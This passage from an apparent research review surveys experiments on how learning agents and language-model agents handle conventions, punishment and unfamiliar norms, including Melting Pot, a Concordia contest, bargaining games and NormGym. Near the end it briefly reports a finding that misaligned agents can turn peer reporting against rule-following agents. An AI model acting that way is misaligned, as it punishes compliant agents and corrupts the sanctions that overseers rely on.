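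Exploitation can't be the whole explanation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma game, prosocial A3C agents earned only 5.7 as visitors to hosts that always cooperate, whereas selfish ones earned 30.9. An agent gets 4 points for cheating a cooperator and 3 for cooperating with one, a difference too small to explain the gap by itself. The rules for leaving the game may explain some of it. After each encounter, the player with the lower payoff is out for 200 steps, and in a tie the player that fired stays in. A cheat always beats a cooperator and can move on to the next one. A cooperative agent ties with these hosts, so it stays in only if it fires first, and sharing rewards gives it little reason to care which player stays.

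Clean Up is an exception to the general result, because only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than agents acting at random. Without shared rewards, no agent had a reason to start cleaning. To succeed, agents would need to share the work with partners that contribute and protect themselves against those that don't, but neither kind of training taught them to distinguish between the two.

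### The larger suite of 2022

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios. It also added roles, so that players in the same game can have different abilities or preferences.

The new version of Allelopathic Harvest has two visitor scenarios, one with hosts that plant green and one with hosts that plant red. All the visitors prefer red. An agent that ignores its hosts and eats whatever is ripe will earn up to twice as much in the red field, because red berries are worth more to it. The difference in reward between the two scenarios therefore reflects the visitors' preference for red as well as their ability to adapt.

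Agapiou and colleagues trained each algorithm three times on every substrate. A3C, renamed ACB, came first, followed by V-MPO and OPRE. In 2021, the order had been V-MPO, OPRE, A3C. The researchers' main hypothesis is that A3C improved because they had added a component, already used in V-MPO in 2021, that keeps rewards of very different sizes on a common scale. If they are right, a technical detail unrelated to social behaviour moved A3C from last place to first.

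Prosocial agents again scored lower overall but did best in several games, including Clean Up and Commons Harvest: Open. In a few groups of games, such as Collaborative Cooking, all agents scored about as well in the test scenarios as agents acting at random.

Rescaling the scores caused problems too. In the game Coins, the random agent did so badly that every trained agent looked good, but when the researchers watched the agents play, they found that none had learned to cooperate. In a cooking scenario, the random agent beat all the others because it stayed out of the competent hosts' way and the trained agents didn't. In more than a dozen scenarios, at least one kind of exploiter did no better than the random agent, so that exploiter's score is a poor measure of how much reward was available.

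The researchers used standard algorithms of that time and didn't tune them for top performance. They present these results as a rough indication of what such methods can do and encourage others to run their own baselines.

### Which abilities did the contest entries have?

Twenty-three outside teams took part in the Melting Pot contest. The organisers tested 26 final entries on 51 held-out scenarios, most of them for 80 episodes per scenario. On a scale where 1 is the best baseline score from Melting Pot 2.0, the average entry scored about 1.2.

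Better scores don't necessarily come from better social skills. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which abilities the entries had. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the demands it makes on agents, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following conventions. Of the sixteen labels, the researchers kept seven that were associated with lower scores and didn't duplicate one another, including one for being a visitor.

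For each entry, their model estimates an ability $\theta_j$ for each demand $j$, and a "base chance" $\rho$ of doing well where a demand is absent. The expected score in scenario $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, is a product of seven factors:

$$\Lambda_i=\prod_{j=1}^{7}\lambda_{i,j},\qquad \lambda_{i,j}=\begin{cases}\theta_j & \text{if scenario } i \text{ makes demand } j,\\ \rho & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

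If an entry has a base chance of 0.95 and an ability of 0.5 at following conventions, the model predicts a score of $0.95^6\times0.5\approx0.37$ in a scenario that demands only this ability, and $0.95^7\approx0.70$ in one that demands none of the seven abilities. Because the factors multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another.

Tešić and colleagues examined only the entries whose scores the model predicted reasonably well. Among these, the top entries had much higher base chances, meaning they did well when a scenario made none of these social demands. Some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity and for following conventions than some of the high scorers. The organisers reported that the winning team submitted a policy written by hand for each substrate. The researchers suspect that the leading entries gained much of their advantage in scenarios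 that don't reward prosocial ability.

That suspicion is plausible, but the ability estimates are easy to misread. Suppose two entries both score 0.35 in scenarios that demand only convention following, but one has a base chance of 0.95 and the other 0.90. Their estimated abilities are then $0.35/0.95^6\approx0.48$ and $0.35/0.90^6\approx0.66$. The second entry gets the higher estimate because it does worse at everything else. So the finding about lower-scoring entries may mean only that they lost less when conventions mattered, not that they followed conventions more closely.

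The model also ignores differences between substrates. If the scenarios that require following conventions come mostly from substrates where an entry plays badly for other reasons, the model will underestimate that entry's ability to follow conventions. The researchers acknowledge this and say they had too little data to correct for it.

The contest provides even less evidence about punishment. The sanctioning and teaching labels applied to exactly the same scenarios, so no analysis of the scores could separate the two abilities. The researchers kept the teaching label, and entries' scores on it barely differed.

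### A similar contest for language models

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., December 2025) describes a 2024 contest that applied the same ideas to language-model agents. Concordia is a text-based simulator in which a "game master" program determines the outcome of what agents try to do. The agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, organised a strike, negotiated an alliance between two villages and competed in a reality show. As in Melting Pot, they played as residents and as visitors, in scenarios that the teams hadn't seen.

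All the agents used the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that no team could win by paying for a better one. The 25 teams that submitted agents wrote only the surrounding code, such as a memory or instructions on how to think through a decision.

The average score was 0.426, where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest scores theoretically possible in each scenario. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline called the "rational agent". Scores were ten to twenty percentage points lower in scenarios labelled as requiring persuasion, negotiation, coordination, convention following or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The organisers assigned these labels before the contest began, so the results could not influence them. The lowest-scoring agents were typically weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

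Discouraging antisocial behaviour is the contest's nearest equivalent to sanctioning. The contest can't establish whether language models find this harder than cooperating, because the two settings labelled for it, the reality show and the strike, also require persuasion and calculation. Only the reality show, of the five settings, is labelled for convention following, so the drop in scores may reflect something else that makes that setting difficult.

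Smith and colleagues also note that several teams reported much higher scores for their agents on the practice scenarios, which points to overfitting. They add that there were only 14 held-out scenarios and that the model, Gemma 2, sometimes produced no relevant output. Gemma 2 was small even for 2024, so the results are weak evidence of what the strongest language models can do now.

Besides scoring the agents, the organisers had a language model read their logs and rate traits such as fairness, empathy and consistency from 1 to 5. Agents with higher ratings tended to earn more. The logs also showed that some agents got distracted or behaved differently from how their code was meant to work, which a low score alone would not have shown. But an agent can be fair and consistent while breaking a rule it hasn't noticed.

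### What the hosts' rewards add

A visitor's own reward doesn't measure its effect on the hosts. Melting Pot therefore proposes a secondary measure, the background per-capita return, or the average reward of the unfamiliar co-players (here, the hosts). In Allelopathic Harvest, for example, it could show whether visitors that eat without planting leave less for the hosts.

Prosocial agents look much better by this measure, because strangers earned more on average when playing with them than with selfish agents. The main exceptions were the chemistry and cooking games, where the prosocial agents had never learned to do their part. Strangers often earned more with the agents that did worse for themselves, and the main score does not measure that benefit.

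An average can hide inequality, so the designers also measure how evenly rewards are spread among the hosts. In a game based on Chicken, where a player does best by being aggressive towards a partner that gives way, prosocial visitors greatly increased the hosts' average reward but made the hosts' rewards slightly less equal. The designers suspect that not every host found a prosocial visitor to exploit.

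The hosts' rewards still don't measure compliance. Their average reward may not change at all when a visitor breaks a silly rule. A visitor that correctly enforces the hosts' rules may even lower their rewards, since the host it punishes loses points. A visitor that never punishes anyone could therefore look better for the group, at least in the short run.

Counting what the agents do would be more direct. Melting Pot's software already registers events such as one player hitting another or eating an apple, and its designers use these events to train their bots. In Allelopathic Harvest, researchers could use similar records to count how often visitors plant the hosts' colour, how often residents hit the green-planter and how often they hit one another by mistake. These counts would distinguish a visitor that joined in the planting from one that only ate. To study silly rules this way, researchers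 would first have to build hosts that enforce one, as Li and colleagues later did in NormGym.

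## What happens when an agent meets a group with a different convention?

In Melting Pot, visitors earned little when their hosts all collected a colour the visitors weren't used to. More practice with their own partners might not have helped, because a game can have several good solutions that fail when players mix them. In the smallest example, two players choose B or S at the same moment, and each gets a point only if their choices match.

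| | Partner plays B | Partner plays S |
|---|---|---|
| Play B | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Play S | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose a learner's partner plays B with probability $p$. The learner scores $p$ on average from playing B and $1-p$ from playing S, so B is the better choice when $p$ is above one half. The same is true for the partner, so a slight lean towards B early in training grows until both always play B. In another training run, the early lean may be towards S, and both players end up always playing S. Each pair then scores 1 in every round of self-play and has nothing left to learn. But if a player from one pair meets a player from the other, they score 0 in every round.

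Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, record such results in a cross-play matrix, whose entry $X_{ij}$ is the expected return when policy $i$ plays with policy $j$. If two of four training runs settle on B and two on S, the matrix is

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The self-play scores on the diagonal are all perfect, so the four agents look equally good on those scores alone, but the other twelve entries average one third. Agents with the same convention have similar rows, so one of the methods in *ConventionPlay* clusters the rows to group agents by convention.

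An agent could hedge by choosing at random, which earns 0.5 on average with everybody, including its old partners. Over many rounds, it can do better by copying its partner's last choice. If the partner always picks the same letter, the agent loses at most one round. But two copiers that start on different letters swap letters every round and never match. If both instead choose at random after each mismatch, they lose on average only one more round after the first.

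### A visitor with the wrong taboo

When the convention is a norm, a visitor that breaks it also faces punishment and may itself punish the wrong agents. The rough estimate of the damage below is calculated from the payoffs in Köster and colleagues' berry game, and nobody appears to have tested it experimentally.

Suppose the visitor's home group bans blue berries and the hosts ban red ones. Both colours are harmless and worth 4 points. An agent that is hit loses 35 points. The agent that fires gains 15 points if the target has a mark and loses 20 if it doesn't.

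The break-even points don't depend on which colour is taboo. Eating red is no longer worthwhile once the hosts hit more than 4/35 (about 11%) of those who eat it. Firing the beam is worthwhile only if the probability that the target has a mark is above 20/35 (about 57%).

The 11% threshold applies when the only alternative to a red berry is no berry, but there is usually another colour nearby. An agent that eats a berry every ten steps loses only about 0.8 points by taking a two-step detour, so red stops being worth the risk at a punishment rate of about 2%.

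A visitor that isn't sure of the local rules needs less confidence in a ban to obey it than to enforce it. Let $r$ be the probability that the hosts ban red, and suppose that under such a ban they hit 80% of offenders. A red berry is then worth $4-0.8\times35r=4-28r$ on average, so the visitor should stop eating red, even if it can find nothing else, once $r$ exceeds 14%. It should fire at someone who has just eaten red only if $r$ exceeds 57%, so between 14% and 57% it does best to obey the suspected ban and leave punishment to others.

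A visitor can cross that range quickly. Suppose $r$ starts at 5%, and a player is hit one time in ten after eating a legal berry. A hit after a red berry is then eight times as likely under a ban as without one, so a single hit raises $r$ to 30%, which is enough for the visitor to stop eating red. A second hit would raise $r$ to 77%, which is enough for it to start punishing. But once the visitor has stopped eating red, it can only observe that second hit if another player is hit after eating red.

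That visitor updates its beliefs, but most of the trained agents described so far are tested with frozen weights. The outcome then depends on how they recognise an offender.

A visiting agent that goes by visible marks learned at home to fire at marked players and to avoid blue berries. In the host group, the environment marks players who eat red berries, so the visitor still punishes the right players and earns 15 points per hit without knowing the local rule. But it hasn't learned to avoid red berries itself. It eats about 100 berries in a 1,000-step episode, and about four of them are red if the 24 colours are equally common. If the hosts punish it every time, it loses 140 of the 400 points it makes from berries.

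Its total score may not show this. If there were enough offenders, ten hits on marked hosts would earn it 150 points, more than making up for its own violations. It would then outscore a visitor that obeyed the local rule perfectly but never fired.

Now suppose that players carry no marks but take on the colour of the last berry they ate. The visitor has a frozen classifier, trained on its home group's sanctions, as in CNM agents, to identify blue players as deserving punishment. The payoffs for firing still follow the hosts' rule, under which eating blue is legal. If the classifier assigns a 95% probability that a blue player is an offender, the visitor expects to earn about 13 points by firing. It loses 20 instead, and it keeps making the same mistake because the classifier's weights are frozen.

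The seven hosts eat about 30 blue berries between them in an episode. If the visitor punishes ten of these, it loses 200 points and the hosts lose 350. It ignores players who eat red berries, so it only punishes hosts who are following their own convention. The hosts also punish the visitor because it still eats red berries.

If the hosts are still learning, the damage could last. They cannot tell a visitor's punishment from a local one, and a visitor that hits ten out of thirty blue-eaters punishes at a rate well above the 11% at which a berry stops being worth eating. The hosts might therefore learn to avoid blue, and a single visitor would have added its own group's silly rule to theirs. The visitor loses 20 points per hit, which would normally teach it to stop, but an agent that no longer learns will keep punishing blue-eaters.

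The first visitor punishes correctly only because the environment identifies offenders by the hosts' classification scheme and marks them in a colour the visitor already knows. If the hosts' offenders turned a different colour, it would fail at punishing too. The example also leaves out the time agents spend chasing one another and any punishment the hosts might give a visitor for attacking innocent members. It assumes a fixed chance of punishment, whereas real hosts might miss a visitor more often because it moves in unfamiliar ways, or watch it more closely. These simplifications affect the size of the losses more than who punishes whom.

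### When each side prefers its own rule

In the berry example, it makes no difference to anyone which harmless colour is taboo. Agreeing on a convention is harder when each side does better under its own. Julian Stastny and colleagues study this case in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, a 2021 workshop paper. They call it a bargaining problem, meaning a game in which there are several efficient ways to cooperate but the players prefer different ones.

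The simplest example is a lopsided version of Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two people want to attend a concert together but disagree about which one.

| | Second player: B | Second player: S |
|---|---|---|
| First player: B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First player: S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Which concert is fair depends on the principle used. B gives the larger total payoff, 5 against 4. S gives the worse-off player more, 2 instead of 1. Under a third principle, which maximises the product of the two payoffs, the fair choice is to toss a coin that both players can see. The average payoffs are then 3 and 1.5, with a product of 4.5, whereas always going to the same concert gives a product of 4.

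These principles are called welfare functions, and all three are impartial, meaning that swapping the players' names makes no difference. If two companies train their agents separately with different welfare functions, each agent may insist on a different reasonable arrangement, and both may end up with nothing. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement.

Impartiality rules out some demands. If the choice is between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial principle favours the second. If the payoffs are (3, 2) and (2, 3), every impartial principle allows a coin toss, which gives each player 2.5 on average. Disagreement between reasonable agents is mainly a problem in lopsided games, so the experiments focus on those.

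### What happened in cross-play

Stastny and colleagues compared two lopsided bargaining games with two games that have one obvious way to cooperate, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player collect red and blue coins on a grid. A player gets 1 point for any coin it takes but loses 2 whenever the other player takes a coin of its colour, so both do best overall by leaving each other's coins alone.

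The bargaining games were the repeated version of the concert game above and a modified Coin Game, where two kinds of coin appear at once. Both players must step on a "Cooperation coin" together to take it, and it benefits one of them more. Only the player of the matching colour can take a "Disagreement coin". Always sharing the Cooperation coin gives the largest total payoff. A more equal arrangement lets the disadvantaged player take a Disagreement coin from time to time without retaliation.

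They used two learning methods that are known for producing cooperation. One, LOLA, has each agent take into account how its own behaviour will change what the other learns. It has no explicit welfare function, although each run ends up with an outcome that some welfare function would favour. The other, approximate Markov tit-for-tat or amTFT, works like this:

1. Before play, it trains a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen welfare function, and a punishment policy that minimises the other player's reward.
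2. During play, it compares the other player's reward with what that player would have earned by cooperating, and keeps a tally of the excess.
3. When the tally indicates cheating, it switches to punishment for a while, then cooperates again.

Agents trained with amTFT used either the total reward or an "inequity-averse" welfare function, which subtracts a penalty for unequal rewards.

Because the researchers didn't want to pick one welfare function as the correct one, they scored each pair of agents by whichever function in the experiment rated the outcome highest:

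$$\text{score}=\max_{w}\frac{w(x)-w(d)}{w^{*}-w(d)}.$$

Here $x$ is the outcome the pair reaches, $d$ is the outcome when cooperation fails, and $w^{*}$ is the highest value of the welfare function $w$ across all outcomes. In the concert game, a pair scores 1 if both always choose B or both always choose S, and 0 if they never match.

In the two games with one obvious way to cooperate, agents from separate training runs typically cooperated. In the bargaining games, scores dropped slightly when agents from separate runs had the same welfare function, and a lot when their welfare functions differed. LOLA agents had the same trouble in the concert game, even though nobody had given them different goals. Some runs settled on B and others on S, as in the two-letter game at the start of this section.

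The scores for amTFT in the modified Coin Game show how uneven the failures were. Rows show which welfare functions the first player accepts, and columns show which the second player accepts. The last row and column are for flexible agents, which accept either function.

| | Total reward | Inequity-averse | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
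| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Two agents with different principles scored 0.12 in one seating and 0.92 in the other. This makes sense if the first player benefits more from the Cooperation coin. When that player cares only about the total, it treats the other's Disagreement coins as cheating. If the two swap principles, the advantaged player would tolerate an occasional Disagreement coin, but its partner never takes one. So a difference in principles does little harm unless one player takes coins that the other's principle doesn't allow.

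The researchers confirm that amTFT agents in this game misclassified some moves as cheating and punished them, although the other player was following an impartial welfare function. This is experimental evidence of the kind of misdirected punishment in the berry example. The agent detects a departure from its own norm and wrongly treats the other player as having none. In the concert game, it makes the opposite mistake. Nobody gains by choosing the wrong concert, so amTFT detects no cheating and does nothing, and both players keep scoring zero.

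Stastny and colleagues excluded some runs from these results. In the concert game, they discarded amTFT runs that were supposed to maximise the total but learned the equal outcome instead. In the modified Coin Game, they discarded LOLA runs in which neither agent learned to collect coins. The remaining LOLA runs mostly found fairly equal outcomes, so the ones labelled "utilitarian" differed only slightly from the rest, and pairing agents with different labels caused little extra failure. The amTFT scores are therefore the better test of what happens when principles truly differ.

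### Agents that can switch norms

The proposed remedy is a norm-adaptive policy, which follows different norms depending on what has happened so far. The researchers built one by giving amTFT a set of welfare functions instead of a single one. When the other player deviates, the agent checks whether the deviation fits another welfare function in its set. If so, the agent picks again from the set, possibly at random, and continues. It punishes the other player only if no function in the set fits the deviation.

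This helped a great deal in the seating with the worst clash, which had scored 0.12. Making the second player flexible raised the score to 0.69, and making the first player flexible raised it to 0.91. Cooperation failed only when the two players' sets had no welfare function in common. Stastny and colleagues argue that accepting more welfare functions leaves both players at least as well off, but several scores in the table dropped when a player became flexible. The largest drop, from 0.82 to 0.69, came when the second player became flexible while the first still accepted only the total reward. Those two players had already agreed, so the added flexibility may have introduced a disagreement. The other drops were 0.07 or less and may be noise.

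The flexible agent has several advantages: it knows the other player's rewards, it has an accurate model of the game, and its designers have specified both of the principles it might meet. If a stranger follows a principle outside that set, the agent still treats the stranger as a cheat. The fixed list of rules in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's model similarly leads a newcomer to misunderstand a rule that isn't on the list, but the flexible agent also punishes the stranger.

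### The price of flexibility

A flexible agent usually ends up with the arrangement its partner prefers. In the concert game, a first player that accepts either concert will end up at S with a partner that accepts only S, and will earn 2 per round instead of 4. Partners therefore gain more from refusing to compromise when the agent gives way more readily.

Stastny and colleagues show that designers can't avoid this trade-off with a cleverer algorithm. Let $w$ and $w'$ be two norms that are both in equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by deviating alone. Write $U_i(w,w')$ for what player $i$ earns when the first player follows $w$ and the second follows $w'$. Then

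$$U_i(w,w')\le U_i(w,w)\quad\text{and}\quad U_i(w,w')\le U_i(w',w').$$

When two players follow different norms, each gets no more reward than it would if both followed whichever of the two norms gives it less.

Because $w'$ is an equilibrium, the first player cannot gain by switching to $w$ while the second follows $w'$. The same argument works for the second player and $w$. This proves the bound only when each player follows the norm it prefers, although the paper states it for any pair of norms.

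In the concert game, the bound is 2 points for the first player and 1 for the second. Two stubborn agents can therefore earn at most 3 points in total, compared with 5 or 4 if they agreed. A policy that does better than this with stubborn strangers can't be in equilibrium, which means a partner can take advantage of it.

Stubborn agents can also do much worse than the bound. Suppose each player responds to a deviation by permanently punishing the other as harshly as it can. In the concert game, the first player hurts the second most by always choosing B, and the second hurts the first most by always choosing S. These are their preferred concerts, which they were already choosing, so both would continue as before and get nothing forever.

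It might seem that everyone should simply deploy flexible agents. But a designer's best choice depends on what the other designers do. Suppose two flexible agents end up at B half the time and at S the other half, and ignore the few rounds they waste on the way. The average payoffs per round are then:

| | Second agent flexible | Second agent stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| First agent flexible | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
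| First agent stubborn | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A designer's best choice is a stubborn agent if the other designer's agent is flexible, and a flexible agent otherwise. This has the same structure as the game of Chicken, where each driver wants the other to swerve. If neither designer knows what the other will choose, then in the symmetric equilibrium each deploys a stubborn agent a third of the time. Both agents are then stubborn in one pairing in nine, and those pairings fail completely. Flexibility makes failure rarer, but the designers still have to coordinate on whose agent gives way.

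Outside the concert game, an agent can lose much less by giving way to the group's convention. The berry visitor only has to skip one colour out of 24, and the hosts don't gain from what it gives up. Others can exploit an agent only to the extent that norms affect who gets what.

### When whole groups come into contact

A lone visitor can hardly change its hosts' convention, but two groups that keep meeting might come to share one convention or keep separate ones. *Hierarchical Heuristic Learning towards Efficient Norm Emergence* (2018) tests this with two groups of 100 learning agents and two equally good conventions. When the probability of interacting with the other group was above 0.2, all the agents settled on the same convention, and each convention emerged in about half the runs. Below 0.2, the groups settled on different conventions in some runs.

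The threshold of 0.2 applies to groups that are still forming their conventions, and established groups should be more resistant to change. Suppose one group always plays $a$, the other always plays $b$, and a share $c$ of each agent's interactions is with the other group. An agent that keeps its convention succeeds in a share $1-c$ of its interactions, and one that switches succeeds in a share $c$. Switching improves an agent's success rate only if $c$ is above one half. By this reckoning, two groups with $c=0.3$ would converge if they met early but could keep their separate conventions indefinitely if they met late.

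It also explains who should adapt. If all eight agents meet equally often, $c$ is 1 for a visitor among seven hosts, because the visitor meets only hosts, and 1/7 for each host. The visitor should therefore switch, even if its own convention is somewhat better. A host would gain by switching only if the visitor's convention were worth more than six times as much as the hosts' convention.

Real conventions are often partly compatible. *Emergence of Norms in Interactions with Complex Rewards* (Abeywickrama, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) simulates drivers at a T-junction, where one car turns left in front of another. If the gap is shorter than the other driver would like but not dangerous, both get a positive reward, though not the best one. The drivers are assertive or non-assertive, depending for example on whether they usually drive in a city or the country. Populations of 2,000 or 5,000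 drivers learn in partitions of 1,000. Depending on the experiment, there are more links within partitions or more links between them. There is no punishment, so these are conventions rather than norms.

More links between partitions made the population converge faster and made two partitions more likely to reach a common state. More links within partitions slowed convergence. A wider range of compatible behaviour also made a common state more likely, perhaps because agents that are only roughly right still receive some reward. The results are not entirely clear, since Abeywickrama and colleagues also report that a norm emerged *less* often with more links between partitions. Contact between partitions may unsettle each one's own convention but make any convention that does emerge more likely to be shared.

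Neither study brings together two groups with established habits of punishment. If each group punishes only its own members for adopting the other's convention, the two conventions should persist longer. If each also punishes outsiders, agents lose more reward whenever the groups meet, and they might switch conventions sooner or avoid the other group.

Contact doesn't guarantee agreement among language-model agents either. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested negotiations between agents with differing constraints and found that an agent that only summarised everyone's position could not break a deadlock. They conclude that such systems need some way to arbitrate. The agents in the concert game have no equivalent of the courts and other institutions people use for this, and can rely only on each other's moves.

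### Adapt or hold out?

A lone visitor facing a silly rule is better off adapting. Obeying the rule requires only a few short detours, while ignoring it could lose the visitor a third of its reward, and the visitor has almost no chance of changing the hosts' minds. Enforcing its home rule is even worse, because doing so harms hosts who have done nothing wrong by their own standards.

An agent that always adapts keeps bad conventions going. Sriraman and colleagues give the example of a new chef who could adopt a kitchen's existing division of tasks or, if the other cooks have the skills for it, suggest a better one. An agent trained only with partners that never change defers to its partner's convention, however poor, because it has never met a partner that could switch.

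Sometimes it's worth testing whether the partner can switch to a better convention. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per round under the current convention and would earn 3 under a better one, with 20 rounds left. Trying the better convention once loses the agent 1 point. If the partner then switches, the agent gains 2 extra points in each of the other 19 rounds, for a total of 38. The attempt is therefore worthwhile even if there is only a 3% chance that the partner will follow. Testing a norm can risk far more. In the berry game, an agent that tests whether red is really taboo may lose 35 points trying to gain 4.

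A group's sanctions can also be a poor guide to what it disapproves of. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, found that misaligned agents can turn peer reporting against agents that comply with the rules. A newcomer that learns what is wrong by watching which agents are sanctioned could then learn to avoid good behaviour. Following the majority isn't safe either. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, groups of language-model agents drifted towards the majority's view over repeated rounds of discussion, even when a minority of experts disagreed and the moderator initially opposed the majority.

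An agent can decide about each of its rules separately, though. Suppose a berry-game agent arrives with two taboos, one on a harmless berry and one on the poisonous one, and doesn't know which is which. Dropping a taboo saves it a detour worth about 0.8 points per berry, while eating the poison loses it about 11. A taboo is therefore worth keeping if it has more than about a 7% chance of being the useful one, so the agent should keep both. It can do this and still obey the hosts' ban on red. But it should stop punishing violations of the old taboos, because firing at someone the hosts consider innocent loses 20 points whether or not the berry was poisonous.

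For bans like these, a sensible visitor would keep obeying its own group's bans, obey the local ones too, and punish only violations of the local ones. This stops working when the two groups' rules conflict. Li and colleagues include norms in NormGym for dividing a contested resource, and an agent usually can't obey two different rules for this at once. One agent then has to give way and may get the smaller share, as in the concert game.

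## Can current agents work out an unknown norm from other agents' behaviour?

The visitor in the berry example could calculate when to obey because it knew which bans were possible and what it would lose by violating each one. A newcomer to a real group usually knows neither. Two experiments from 2026 put language-model agents in that position. In NormGym, Li and colleagues send a newcomer into a simulated café where everybody else already follows a made-up rule. The best model finished its task without a violation in just over half of the tests. In an experiment by Wynn and colleagues, the newcomer joins a debate whose members stop sharing their reasoning with anyone who breaks the group's writing rule. These newcomers often picked up the rule, but they also picked up the members' pointless habits.

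### Fifty invented norms

The 50 norms in NormGym are all silly rules and come in four families.

| Family | Norms | What it restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Where agents may go | Nobody may leave by the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | How or when they may move | Nobody may move on two turns in a row |
| Coordination | 16 | How they queue at a counter | The queue goes one step right, then straight back |
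| Allocation | 11 | Who gets a shared resource | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom one, blue by the right one |

The world is a grid seen from above, drawn as one of ten public places such as a café, a bank or a library. It holds six to ten agents in orange, green or blue shirts. The newcomer must reach two goals in order, for example a seat and then a door.

Scripts control all the other agents. At every step, each script predicts where the others will move next and finds the best route to its own agent's goal, ruling out any move that breaks the norm. During the learning phase, one agent's script runs without this restriction, so that agent breaks the norm.

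The learning phase lasts 200 steps and always takes place in the café. At each step the newcomer sees a picture of the scene, a list of positions and a record of its last ten steps. It then chooses a move and writes down its best guess at the norm, with a confidence between 0 and 1. It gains 10 points for each goal and loses 0.1 per step, 5 for a collision and 20 for a violation, so one violation cancels out the points from both goals.

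After that, the newcomer has to keep its last guess. For each norm, it plays three new episodes in the café and three in a place it has never seen, of up to 100 steps each. All the other agents now obey the norm. The direct route always breaks the norm. For instance, if the bottom door is forbidden, the newcomer first has to go to a seat near that door.

Task success is the share of the two goals that the newcomer reaches. Joint success counts only episodes in which the newcomer reaches both goals without a violation. An agent that never moves therefore scores zero on both measures.

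### How well the newcomers did

The table gives the main results in per cent.

| Newcomer | Joint success, café | Joint success, unseen places | Task success, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 51.3 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 40.7 | 86.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 16.7 | 90.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 3.3 | 4.0 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7 | 88.7 | 99.7 |
| Best human performance | 88.0 | 88.0 | 100.0 |

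Ministral did best of four small open models. All four had trouble even reaching their goals, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they can work out norms. Li and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, which were released or announced in September 2026.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed 84 of its 150 café episodes when it wasn't told the norm, but only 14 when it was. So most of its failures came from not knowing the norm rather than from being unable to follow it.

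The 88% human figure counts only the best performance on each norm. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, or about four people per norm. The figure shows that the norms are learnable, which is all that Li and colleagues claim, but an average person might have done much worse.

The ranking of the top two models is also less certain than it looks in the table. Each model learned each norm only once and used the same guess in all three of that norm's café episodes, so the 150 episodes carry about as much information as 50 to 150 independent ones. The standard error of Opus 5's score is therefore roughly 4 to 7 points. Opus 5 also did better on the queueing norms (66.7% to 20.8%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the allocation norms (48.5% to 30.3%).

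Opus 5 did only slightly worse in a new place, succeeding in 77 episodes compared with 83 in the café. One would expect this if the model carries over a sentence such as "leave by the left door", which makes sense in a library as well as a café.

### Networks that learned the café

Li and colleagues also trained ordinary reinforcement-learning agents, one for each norm. Each was a deep Q-network, which estimates how much reward will follow from each possible action. It practised in the café for a million steps, 5,000 times as many as a language model had. The better version, which used a convolutional neural network to process the map, reached 12.7% joint success in the café (19 episodes) and 2.0% elsewhere (3 episodes).

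These agents had probably learned which squares of the café carried penalties, not the norm. Another cause of the drop was that the networks hadn't learned how to find their way around an unfamiliar room. The same kind of network, trained without penalties for violations or collisions, had a task success of 98.3% in the café and only 34.3% in other places.

The results for the access norms help to separate the two causes. In the café, joint success on these norms was 44.4% and task success was 55.6%, so joint success was about four fifths of task success. In new places the figures were 8.3% and 26.4%, a ratio of less than a third. The ratio should have stayed roughly the same if the networks had only got lost more often, so they were also obeying the norms less.

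Even in the café, the networks mostly learned from the penalties to keep still. They waited on about 55% of steps, and in a fifth of the episodes they only waited. When the researchers added a reward for every step towards the goal, task success rose from 16.0% to 54.7%, but joint success fell from 12.7% to 7.3%. An agent that learns only from its own penalties can learn that moving is risky without learning which moves are allowed.

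### Which evidence changes a newcomer's mind

The language models write down their guesses about the norm, so researchers can check what makes those guesses better. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol compare every guess with the true norm and score it from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (the same rule in other words). Seven models, 50 norms and 200 steps produced 70,000 scores. Thirty people reviewed a sample and agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol about 70% of the time, but they had seen its scores and reasons first, which may have swayed them.

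The stronger models' guesses about the norm improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then hardly at all, although the models kept breaking the norm and being sanctioned for it. Their guesses improved most after their own violations, less after others' violations, and barely at all after watching others comply. Most of the human participants said they had learned by watching others, or equally by watching and by making mistakes.

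In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another shirt group. The other agents made 173 such moves between steps 40 and 96, none of which was sanctioned. The model did not revise this inference until step 96, when it was sanctioned for a move of its own.

In NormGym every violation immediately brings a red cross, so a single unpunished move should have refuted this belief. The model's instructions don't guarantee perfect enforcement, which could explain a few unpunished violations but not 173. Even if the model assumed that the group punished only one violation in ten, the chance that all 173 would go unpunished would be $0.9^{173}$, or about one in 80 million.

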